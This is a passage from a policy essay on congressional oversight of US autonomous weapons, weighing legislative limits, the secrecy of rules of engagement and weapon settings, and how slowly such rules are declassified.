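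This would give Congress more influence over the use of autonomous weapons than any current notice law does, and Congress would have that influence before an attack instead of after it. But it is legally doubtful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a bill and presenting it to the President. An objection from one committee does not meet that requirement, so a future Secretary might send the notice and treat any objection as advice. The committees would still have 30 days to ask questions, hold a hearing or threaten the weapon's funding.

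The main argument for a law is that it would stop the Pentagon from changing the rules without a vote in Congress, as it can with a directive. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress in October to put strong limits in the final bill, so that the military develops AI safely, ethically and in line with its legal obligations.

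Opponents of detailed legislation can reply that a rule written for today's drones may make little sense in five years, and that Congress may not update it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest keeping some power to waive the rules and having them expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. They also point out that the Senate text does not address the directive's existing waiver, so the Pentagon and Congress could disagree about whether it would still apply.

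The Senate text also draws objections from the other side. It would make it US policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, which could encourage the military to field weapons faster than it can check them. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If the office has too few testers, it may not be able to meet the legal duty to test every weapon against a clever enemy.

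Congress also has clearer constitutional authority to regulate which weapons the military buys and how it tests them than to direct how commanders fight. This may partly explain why the bills cover fielding in detail and ROE only briefly. But the constitutional objection is much weaker against laws that would let Congress see the rules, because a requirement to keep records or report them to a committee does not tell a commander how to fight.

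### Why ROE are secret

Commanders keep ROE secret because an enemy who knows them can exploit them. If pilots are forbidden to attack a certain bridge, the enemy can move supplies across it or park missile launchers beside it. American troops in Afghanistan complained that Taliban fighters had learned to drop their rifles and walk away after an ambush, knowing the troops could not shoot unarmed people. Wartime rules can stay secret for years after a war. Senator Barry Goldwater published declassified ROE from the Vietnam War in the *Congressional Record* in 1985, ten years after the war ended.

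The case for secrecy is even stronger for weapon settings, because software will keep applying a rule that an enemy is exploiting, whereas a soldier may notice the problem. If Gray learned that the munitions abort when a car or bus is within 150 meters, it could park a bus next to each radar, which would protect the radars and endanger any passengers. If it learned of the five-minute limit on lost links, it would know how long to jam them. The settings may also need to stay secret after the operation, because the same software could be used in the next war.

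Some rules work better when everyone knows them. In May 2020 the US Navy warned ships in the Persian Gulf that it might treat armed vessels that came within 100 meters of a US warship as a threat. The Navy added that its ROE had not changed. A public warning makes an accidental clash less likely, because a captain who only wants to harass a ship knows what distance to keep. Such warnings are more valuable when a ship's defenses are automatic, because the software can't distinguish a bluff from an attack.

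Much other information would be of little use to an enemy. The Pentagon could publish its general policy on autonomous weapons, the number it has approved, the number of waivers and the rank of the officials who may authorize the weapons' use. The fiscal 2026 act already requires each waiver notice sent to the committees to be unclassified, which makes it easier to release later. A yearly count of waivers would reveal even less than the notices.

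Publishing approval levels could help an adversary. If Gray knew that only the Secretary could let the munitions search for silent radars, its crews would realize that switching off their radars might gain them several hours while commanders sought approval. The Pentagon could avoid this by publishing the normal rule and keeping the exceptions for each operation secret. For example, it could publish a rule that only the Secretary or a combatant commander may authorize autonomous attacks on people.

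### How much the public learned in 2023

This information reaches the public slowly. The text of the standing rules was 18 years old when the Pentagon released it to John Greenewald, and anyone can now read it on his website, The Black Vault.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The core rules were unclassified from the start, so the Pentagon could have published them in 2005. Army lawyers had described many of them in their handbook before 2023, so the release contained less new information than readers might expect from its 140 pages. It mainly added the exact wording, the method for developing ROE and the numbering of the supplemental measures.

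By comparison, lawsuits led to the release of redacted versions of the presidential rules on counterterrorism strikes after about one to four years. Those policies were much better known than the standing rules, and reporters knew roughly what to ask for.

If a Secretary adds a measure on autonomous weapons in 2027 and the public waits as long as it did for the 2005 instruction, the document would be released in 2045, probably with the measure redacted. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information automatically declassifies most records after 25 years, which for the 2005 instruction would be at the end of 2030. But agencies can exempt some information, including parts of war plans that are still in effect, so the instruction's measures might remain secret even then.

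The 2023 text already shows that measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval. The Pentagon could confirm whether any of them covers autonomous weapons without releasing the measures themselves. The public would then know whether the Secretary has reserved the decision to use these weapons, and an enemy would learn almost nothing about how the weapons operate.
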